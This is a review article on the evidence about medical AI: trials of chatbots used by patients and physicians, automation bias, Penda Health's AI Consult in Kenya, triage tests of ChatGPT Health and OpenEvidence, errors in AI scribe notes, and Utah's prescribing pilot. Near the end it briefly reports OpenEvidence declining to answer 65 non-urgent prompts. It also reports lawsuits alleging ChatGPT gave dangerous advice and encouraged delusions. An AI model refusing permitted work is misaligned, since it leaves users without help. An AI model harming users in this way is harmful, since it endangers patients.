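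Adlam reports in *LLM chatbots look smart in tests* that the trial had 1,298 adult participants in the UK and used ten scenarios designed by physicians. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual sources. Participants had to decide whether the person in the scenario needed care and where to seek it, such as an emergency department or a family doctor.

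When the models worked alone, they gave accurate lists of possible diagnoses and accurate advice on where to seek care. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a dramatic drop in accuracy when people supplied the information. Some participants left out important details or misread the model's first reply. The models sometimes gave too much weight to a single term, or gave different advice to people who described similar symptoms.

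The researchers also read 30 of the conversations. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes generated misleading or incorrect information. Thirty conversations are enough to show that both participants and models contributed to the drop, but not to measure how much of it each caused.

The man with suspected appendicitis might type that he has had a stomach ache since yesterday and feels sick, without mentioning that the pain has moved to the lower right. A model that would have identified appendicitis from a doctor's summary might then suggest food poisoning and rest, which would be a reasonable answer to what he typed.

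Participants read about the symptoms instead of feeling them, so real patients may do better or worse than they did. Real patients know things about their symptoms that the scenarios don't mention, but they don't have a physician's list of the relevant facts. All three models date from 2024, and a newer one that asked more questions before answering might lose less information.

Many developers test chatbots on simulated patients, often played by another language model. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that in Bean and co-authors' study, neither these simulations nor high benchmark scores predicted how badly people would do with the chatbots. Simulated patients may describe their symptoms better than real patients do.

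### Physicians who receive faulty advice

Physicians should be better than the public at spotting bad medical advice, especially if they have learned how language models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

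Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional references and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians could see the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group had written them.

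| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases for which both groups saw unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, scores on the altered cases fell twice as much, by about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis.

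Automation bias explains only part of that fall. The trial had no group without the model, so it compares wrong advice with right advice. Some physicians probably abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the planted error, but others would have missed the diagnosis anyway and lost only the help that the other group received. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but it does show that physicians were still vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training.

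Experience also protects only partly against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who told 27 radiologists that a new AI product was suggesting how to classify mammograms. The researchers had in fact chosen the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

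#### Citations can make a wrong answer persuasive

A doctor can check a model's answer against its sources, but sources can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using CORA, a retrieval system that ran on Llama 4 Scout. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported that answer, and could change their own.

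The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. This was not a randomised trial, and a second look at a question may improve accuracy even without a model. The study also compared the physicians' judgment of the citations with what they did.

| When the physician and CORA disagreed | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
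|---|---|---|
| CORA was right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row rests on only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random. Wrong answers with plausible citations may have come from harder questions, or physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its citation more generously. Still, checking sources seems to have filtered out wrong answers well when the citations looked irrelevant and poorly when they looked relevant. Other ways of explaining AI advice may not protect people either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy even when they saw visual explanations.

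### Physicians who receive ordinary advice

Most trials give physicians whatever the model produces, right or wrong. The best-known early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either GPT-4 alongside conventional resources or conventional resources alone. Each had an hour for up to six written cases. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians using only conventional resources, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

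Later trials found clearer benefits. *AI Consilium* reports that in a 2025 trial by the same group, physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on managing patients but took longer. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested two fixed workflows, one where the model gave a first opinion and one where it gave a second, and both improved diagnosis. Physicians using a model did not clearly beat the model alone in either trial.

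*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI assistant in simulated consultations rather than written cases. Physicians completed 120 consultations without the assistant and 140 with it. They named up to three diagnoses in each, and the researchers counted how often these included the correct one.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) used the past records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with Google's experimental medical system AMIE and one without. Heart specialists graded both assessments blind and preferred the assisted one in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%.

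| | Without the model | With the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues: median diagnostic reasoning score | 74% | 76% | +2 points, not significant |
| Simulated consultations: right diagnosis in the top three | 65% | 75% | +12.3 points after adjustment |
| O’Sullivan and colleagues: assessments with a clinically significant error | 24.3% | 13.1% | −11.2 points |
| O’Sullivan and colleagues: assessments with important content missing | 37.4% | 17.8% | −19.6 points |

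The 12.3-point gain has a confidence interval of 2.7 to 22.6, so the true benefit could be small. In the cardiology trial, much of the benefit came from more complete answers, though the specialists found some of them too detailed. Only nine general cardiologists took part, and many of the researchers worked for Google.

The cardiologists noticed a probably significant hallucination in 6.5% of the cases in which they had access to AMIE. In one, AMIE described a heart muscle abnormality that was not in the imaging report, then corrected itself when the cardiologist questioned it. The cardiologists could not report hallucinations they missed, so 6.5% is a minimum.

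#### Good advice that physicians leave out

*First, do NOHARM* also includes a randomised trial, with 101 American generalist physicians and a much stronger model, GPT-5.4. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues had each physician write plans for six specialist consultations: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available, and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored modestly higher when AI was available, but the assisted physicians still scored below many AI systems alone.

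Part of the reason is that many physicians hardly used the assistant. Only 72 of the 101 sent it a message, and when they did, they averaged 1.8 exchanges per case. They also left many of its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all its suggestions to their own, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's answers to their messages, so the physicians were contributing something the model had missed.

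The marking may exaggerate how much the physicians lost by leaving out suggestions. Eight language models proposed the actions on the marking list and specialists then rated them, so the list may favour the kind of plan a model writes. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy doctor might do without recording, but the list also contained tests and drugs, which a doctor would normally record.

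*AI Consilium* cites a pooled analysis in which clinicians with language models did better on several measures of diagnosis. The benefit varied widely, and the analysis found substantial risks of bias, including a tendency for journals to publish favourable results.

### Trials with patients in clinics

#### A chatbot that takes the history

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at two hospitals in western China with 2,069 patients or their carers. Before seeing a specialist, some talked to a chatbot called PreA, which asked about their symptoms and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and tests. For the comparison group, the specialist received a report containing only the patient's age and sex.

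Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes with PreA and 4.4 without it. With PreA, patients found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Specialists also rated the coordination of care much higher, which is unsurprising because the report they received without PreA contained almost nothing. Patients spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, more than the 1.3 minutes doctors saved per consultation. The trial did not measure whether anyone's health improved.

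The trial compared PreA's reports with the specialists' notes. They agreed on diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and on tests in 70.7%, and disagreed in at most 5.7%. The remaining notes were blank, so agreement was at least 92% in the cases that could be compared.

That figure may be generous, because Tao and colleagues counted a report as agreeing if it included the specialist's diagnosis among several acceptable ones, and the specialists had read the report before seeing the patient. They don't seem to have copied it wholesale, since a program trained to tell whether notes came from the PreA groups did little better than chance. But a specialist could have borrowed an idea from the report and written it in the usual style.

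#### Treatment failure in Kenya

The largest of these trials took place in 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o. The tool reads the record as the officer fills it in and shows green for no concern, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. Officers don't have to prompt it, and they can ignore it.

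The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and telephoned them after three days and after 14. They counted treatment as a failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool judged each case.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the difference could be due to chance.

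The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 585 patients without AI and 90 with it, while another had 401 without it and 1,088 with it. If the AI group had more patients at clinics where treatment fails more often, the raw percentages would hide a benefit.

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Their estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. They cite simulations by Sam Waton and Jishnu Das, which indicate that detecting a modest change in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, could take more than 100,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues describe the tool as safe, but the trial recorded only six deaths and 27 admissions, so it could easily have missed a rare harm.

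#### Better notes, similar prescriptions

Experts also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that the notes contained an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher in the AI group, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than in the care. The trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or in the treatment of high blood pressure.

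The officers also often disregarded good advice, which can limit how much a tool reduces treatment failure. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of these visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 72% of the officers' decisions on whether to follow the advice clinically unjustified.

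*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial with 15,965 hospital patients in which a program that was not a language model read heart tracings and warned doctors about patients at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. The program gave one specific warning, about patients who were far more likely to die than those in a Nairobi clinic. The trial shows that advice to doctors can change outcomes, and that it may take roughly this many patients to prove it.

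### Which results conflict

The trials differ in three ways that affect how to compare them.

| Trial | Cases | Advice | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and co-authors | Written scenarios | The model's own | Choice of where to seek care |
| Automation-bias trial | Written cases | Errors planted in half the cases for one group | Diagnostic reasoning |
| Goh and colleagues | Written cases | The model's own | Diagnostic reasoning |
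| Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues | Edited real consultations | The model's own | Quality of the plan |
| O’Sullivan and colleagues | Real patients' past records | The model's own | Specialists' ratings |
| Tao and colleagues | Real patients | The model's own | Consultation time and ratings |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Real patients | The model's own | Treatment failure within 14 days |

The automation-bias trial does not contradict the trials in which models helped. Whether advice helps overall depends on how often it is right, and the figures from the dermatology study give a rough idea of the threshold. When those physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 64% of the time. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they gave up their own answer 35% of the time. Suppose that physicians are right 71% of the time alone, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the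 model's. Advice then does more good than harm if it is right more than about 57% of the time:

0.29 × 0.64 × *a* = 0.71 × 0.35 × (1 − *a*), which gives *a* ≈ 0.57

CORA was right in about 87% of the decisions, well above that threshold, while advice with errors in half the cases is below it. The threshold would differ for other physicians and questions, and people might trust a model less after catching several mistakes.

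Over-reliance and under-reliance can also occur together. The Kenyan officers and the American generalists left out good advice, while the physicians in Pakistan accepted bad advice. The dermatology physicians did both, accepting bad advice and rejecting 36% of the correct answers that would have fixed their mistakes. Telling doctors to trust models less would lead them to accept less bad advice but reject more good advice. They need a way to tell which advice is right, and checking whether a citation appeared to support it was unreliable.

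Goh and colleagues studied much the same question about diagnosis as the later trials but found almost no benefit, so the results do conflict. Chance could explain some of the gap. Physicians may also gain less when they have to think of what to ask. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model's opinion was a fixed part of the work, and the cardiologists could read AMIE's full assessment before they asked anything. But these trials also used different models, cases and scoring, so they can't show that the way of working made the difference.

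The studies of the public are harder to compare. In Bean and co-authors' trial, people had to describe a problem and interpret the answer on their own. PreA asked patients the questions, and a specialist then read its report and saw them. This may have lost less information, but Tao and colleagues did not test whether patients could choose the right care without the specialist. A trial could test this by giving some people a chatbot that waits for their questions and others one that takes a full history first, then comparing where each group decides to seek care.

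## Systems in use: errors found in clinics and consumer products

Randomised trials study people who agreed to take part, usually for a few weeks or months. Companies also offer medical AI to clinics and the general public outside trials. Evidence about errors in these products comes from studies, official decisions, allegations in lawsuits and anecdotes. Only the studies give error rates, and some of those rates come from tests on invented patients.

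### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people in the US connect their medical records and ask for health advice. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it that month in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). News articles such as Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) focused on the finding that the tool under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

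The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without measurements such as vital signs and blood results. They made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and gender, adding an obstacle to getting care, or adding a falsely reassuring or alarming remark. For each of the 960 prompts, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
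- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Three physicians agreed on the correct answers, and for half the scenarios they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. They accepted C or D for appendicitis, so ChatGPT Health could have told the man with pain in his lower right abdomen to see a doctor within two days and still been marked correct. In the 12 scenarios where both C and D were acceptable, 99.5% of its answers were C or D.

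The 51.6% comes from just two conditions for which D was the only correct answer. These were a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

| Emergency | Measurements in the prompt | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Yes | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | No | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Yes | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | No | 0 of 16 |
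| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | Both versions | 0 of 128 |

The team added the last row after a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies. Pooling all six conditions would lower the rate from 51.6% to 17%, but the 17% also depends on which emergencies the researchers chose.

The asthma failures are still worrying. The patient had used a rescue inhaler four times in 12 hours, and the measurements suggested that breathing was beginning to fail, but ChatGPT Health's explanations emphasized that the patient could still speak in full sentences. In some of the diabetic cases, ChatGPT Health gave the right diagnosis but called the stable vital signs reassuring and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

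ChatGPT Health also showed crisis messages inconsistently to users who mentioned suicide. In one scenario where the user had thought of a method, the message appeared in all 16 variants without measurements and in none of the 16 that included them. Across seven suicide scenarios, it appeared in 41 of 224 answers.

#### Objections to the test

The journal's reviewers objected that real patients don't write such orderly prompts or ask for a one-letter answer. One added that the 16 variants hardly changed the results, so the test was effectively smaller than 960 answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they needed uniform prompts to isolate the effects of race, gender and the other changes. They also argued that ChatGPT Health would be unlikely to do better with the incomplete information real users supply. That is plausible, since people left out important details in Bean and co-authors'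 trial. But the prompts also told the tool to answer without asking questions, and questions might have recovered some of those details.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 basic cases to six general models. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself, because OpenAI does not offer it in their region. On the four emergency cases behind the 51.6%, the rate of under-triage depended heavily on the format:

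| Prompt | Answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One letter | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

Every free-text answer that failed had recommended same-day care. The scale has no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so the language models that graded these answers scored them as C, the 24-to-48-hour level. A patient with asthma who saw a doctor that afternoon would be much safer than one who waited two days, but both recommendations get the same score. The same team found the opposite effect in an earlier experiment with a different asthma case. Three models chose the emergency department in every run when they could answer freely, but in at most 24% of runs when they had to give a letter.

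The 51.6% figure was measured on a product, but it can't be used to estimate how many real emergencies the product misses. Ranji, a patient-safety physician, considers the under-triage a clear risk and advises patients not to use public chatbots for triage. The asthma results alone are a good reason for caution, even if the overall percentage is unreliable.

Users may not be able to tell from a chatbot's stated confidence that it has made a mistake. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and rated their confidence as high in every case.

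### The same test on OpenEvidence

In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a search-based tool for doctors. The tool did better on the emergencies, although general models had outscored it on public tests of medical questions.

| | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies under-triaged, with measurements | 56.2% | 0% |
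| Emergencies under-triaged, without measurements | 46.9% | 25% |
| All emergencies under-triaged | 51.6% | 12.5% |
| Stay-at-home cases over-triaged | 64.8% | 68.0% |

Both tools told most people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, so OpenEvidence was more cautious than ChatGPT Health mainly in emergencies. OpenEvidence declined to give a triage level for 65 prompts, all of them non-urgent cases without measurements. When it answered, it was right on 71.3% of the cases with a single correct level, compared with 66.2% for ChatGPT Health. If the refusals count as wrong, OpenEvidence's accuracy falls to about 67%.

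Over-triage is less dangerous than under-triage, but it wastes patients' time and money and brings healthy people into clinics. A doctor using OpenEvidence can overrule it, whereas ChatGPT Health's users may have nobody to ask. The emergency figures for both tools cover only the same two conditions, so they don't establish that OpenEvidence is safer in general.

### Penda Health: a second check on clinicians' decisions

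Penda Health runs the Nairobi clinics where Agweyu and colleagues held their randomised trial. Its first language-model tool, introduced in 2024, gave advice when a clinician clicked a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed the advice from 1,469 visits and found hallucinations in 3.4% and potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8%.

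Some hallucinations came from local shorthand, which is rare in public text. The clinicians wrote "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the model interpreted it as "female genital circumcision". In another case, the model flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

At least part of the harmful advice entered the final record in 67 of 115 cases. The tool also reduced or removed a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 visits. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

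#### Adding local guidelines and workflow

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with AI Consult, the version with green, yellow and red alerts. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda fitted it to the clinics:

- Guidelines. The prompt contained summaries of clinical guidelines, information about Penda's setting and protocols, and examples of problems that deserved each colour.
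- Resources. Penda changed the prompt so that the tool would stop asking for tests its clinics didn't have.
- Thresholds. Missing vital signs triggered a red alert. Penda relaxed the rule for incomplete histories, because it produced too many alerts.
- Timing. In early versions, the check ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change, so Penda moved the check to the moment the clinician finished typing in a field.

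None of this required retraining, which suggests that a written prompt can convey a good deal about local practice. But clinicians still asked for advice that matched the drugs available locally and Kenyan guidelines on meningitis and heart attacks. One clinician kept getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything.

#### Fewer errors in the records

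Korom and colleagues studied AI Consult in 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. The paper's summary reports 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. The error rates below are calculated from the relative reductions and numbers needed to treat the paper reports for the main study period.

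| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The physicians found a treatment error in about half the visits even when clinicians used the tool. They often disagreed about what counted as an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). They judged the care from records, without seeing the patients, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which may have made the same care look better. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used, paid for the study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians.

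Patients' own reports showed no clear difference between the groups. In follow-up calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, but only about 39% of patients answered the call.

#### Red alerts that clinicians ignored

Penda also ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians who didn't have it, recording the alerts they would have seen. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing the alerts made little difference. Penda then coached the clinicians and told each one how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending this way fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

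The later randomised trial added no incentives to follow the advice, which may help explain why it found no clear reduction in treatment failure. Pressure to clear alerts is also risky, because experts in that trial judged 4.2% of the red alerts they reviewed to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Antibiotic spending was about $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, which cost about $0.04 per patient in model fees. The researchers had not planned that spending analysis in advance, so the result needs confirmation.

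Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, credits AI Consult with leading her to notice a whooshing sound in an infant's heart. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would otherwise have sent the child home, but one case can't show how often the tool helps or misleads.

### Errors in AI-written notes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors in these drafts at UC Davis Health clinics in California. In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit.

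| Fault in the draft | Share of 356 notes |
|---|---|
| Left out something the physician would have included | 18.0% |
| Contained invented information | 11.5% |
| Recorded something from the conversation wrongly, or attributed it to the wrong person | 9.3% |
| Contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it | 5.3% |

In one draft, the scribe added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. In another, it stated that the patient had diabetes. The volunteer physicians checked drafts of their own visits from memory, so they could have missed an omitted detail if they had forgotten it too. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also relied on clinicians to check their own notes, and it points out that independent validation is difficult because the products are proprietary.

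Physicians can correct a draft before signing it, but they left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. If serious errors were equally common in edited and unedited notes, about 0.8% of all notes (0.053 × 0.149), or 60 of the 7,545, would have entered the record with a serious error and no edits. The true number could be lower, because physicians are more likely to edit a note with an obvious mistake. Including edited notes could raise the total number with serious errors, because a physician can fix one sentence and overlook another.

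*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from experimental notes and an omission rate of 3.45%. They judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. If the errors were independent, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination (1 − 0.9853²⁰ ≈ 0.26), so the per-sentence rate does not mean that these notes were better than those at UC Davis.

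AI scribes can also copy other people's mistakes into the note. In simulated visits with an interpreter, described in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two scribes carried over 11 and 12 of the interpreter's 20 errors. Of the 10 errors in translating the patient's words, one scribe carried over 8 and the other all 10.

#### How a false entry affects later decisions

One UC Davis draft listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. Suppose the man with abdominal pain mentions that his brother had his appendix out, and the scribe makes a similar mistake, recording the operation as the man's own. The next doctor to read the note might rule out appendicitis and send him home. If the doctor asked a chatbot to summarise the file, it would repeat the error, and checking the summary against the record would not reveal it.

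The error can then spread. A tool like AI Consult bases its advice on what the record contains, and later notes may list the operation again in the man's history. A model trained on the hospital's records would learn from a record in which he developed appendicitis after his appendix had been removed.

False negatives can be just as harmful as false positives. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a simulated medication history in which an AI scribe recorded a prawn allergy as "no known allergies". Staff are unlikely to question an entry like this, because most patients have no allergies to record.

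### Utah's prescribing pilot

In Nairobi and at UC Davis, a clinician makes the final decision. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a state-approved pilot that removes this step gradually. Since October 5, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Review by physicians loosens in three stages:

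| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The state's approval allows the test but is not a finding that the system is safe. Similarly, Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, but that decision is not evidence of how good the tool's advice is.

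The staged review should catch common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. If the first 100 prescriptions contained no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because a system with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making no serious errors in 100 prescriptions (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would have about a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 500. The short list of skin treatments limits the harm from any single mistake, so acne is a sensible place to start. A physician who sees only the system's account of a patient may also approve a wrong prescription, and automation bias makes that more likely.

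### Lawsuits over medical advice

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

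OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, but neither statement specifically addresses medical advice. No court has yet decided whether the allegations in the complaints are true. Even if the states prove every example, they will have shown that ChatGPT can give dangerous advice, but the examples can't be used to estimate how often it does.

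### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

Calculating an error rate requires counts of both errors and uses. Incident reports and lawsuits include only the errors that someone noticed, connected to the product and decided to report. Suppose 20 people report harmful advice from a chatbot. If users report one in ten harmful answers and have asked 100 million questions, the rate is two harmful answers per million questions. If they report one in 1,000 and have asked one million questions, the rate is 20,000 per million. Publicity can also increase the number of reports even if the product hasn't changed.

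Reporting systems can miss many errors. Staff at Penda's clinics filed 12 safety reports during Korom and colleagues' study, but if the physicians' ratings apply to all 39,579 visits, about 20,000 visits contained a treatment error. Most of those errors probably caused no harm that anyone noticed. Seven reports concerned clinicians with AI Consult and five concerned clinicians without it, too few to show which group was safer.

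The reports were still useful for finding out what went wrong. One described a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat who died after seeing a clinician without the tool. AI Consult, running silently, had produced several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs. Another described an infant with low oxygen who died after the tool had recommended oxygen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alert. Penda's reviewers concluded in hindsight that following the tool's advice might have prevented both deaths. Their review also identified a problem with displaying alerts that Penda could fix.

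To measure a rate, a hospital or company would need to count how many times people used the product, have clinicians review a random sample of those uses, and find out what happened to the patients. A comparison group, like Penda's clinicians without access, would help show whether the product changed anything.

| Evidence | Type | Known number of uses | Sample reviewed | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
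| Triage tests of ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence | Measured studies with invented cases | No | 960 test answers each | None |
| Penda's first tool | Measured study | 36,670 visits | 1,469 visits | Follow-up of harmful advice |
| AI Consult, early 2025 | Measured study | 20,589 visits | 5,666 visits, including the comparison group | Phone calls, about 39% answered |
| UC Davis notes | Measured study | 7,545 notes | 356 notes | None |
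| Utah pilot | Official permission | Yes, by design | First 500 patients, then weekly samples | None reported |
| State lawsuits | Allegations | No | None | Individual cases |
| Infant's heart defect | Anecdote | No | None | One confirmed diagnosis |

Samples also need to be large enough and reasonably recent. Of the 356 notes, 5.3% had potentially serious errors, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. The scribe at UC Davis and the first Penda tool date from 2024, and companies can change a model without changing the product's name, so an error rate from one review may not apply to later versions.

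Consumer chatbots are the hardest to monitor because the company has the conversations, while hospitals and clinics have the records of what happened to users afterward. When the editors of *Nature Medicine* asked Ramaswamy and colleagues for data on actual use of ChatGPT Health, the researchers had none. The product's link to medical records might let researchers, with users' consent, take a random sample of people it had told to wait and check how many needed emergency care within the next two days.
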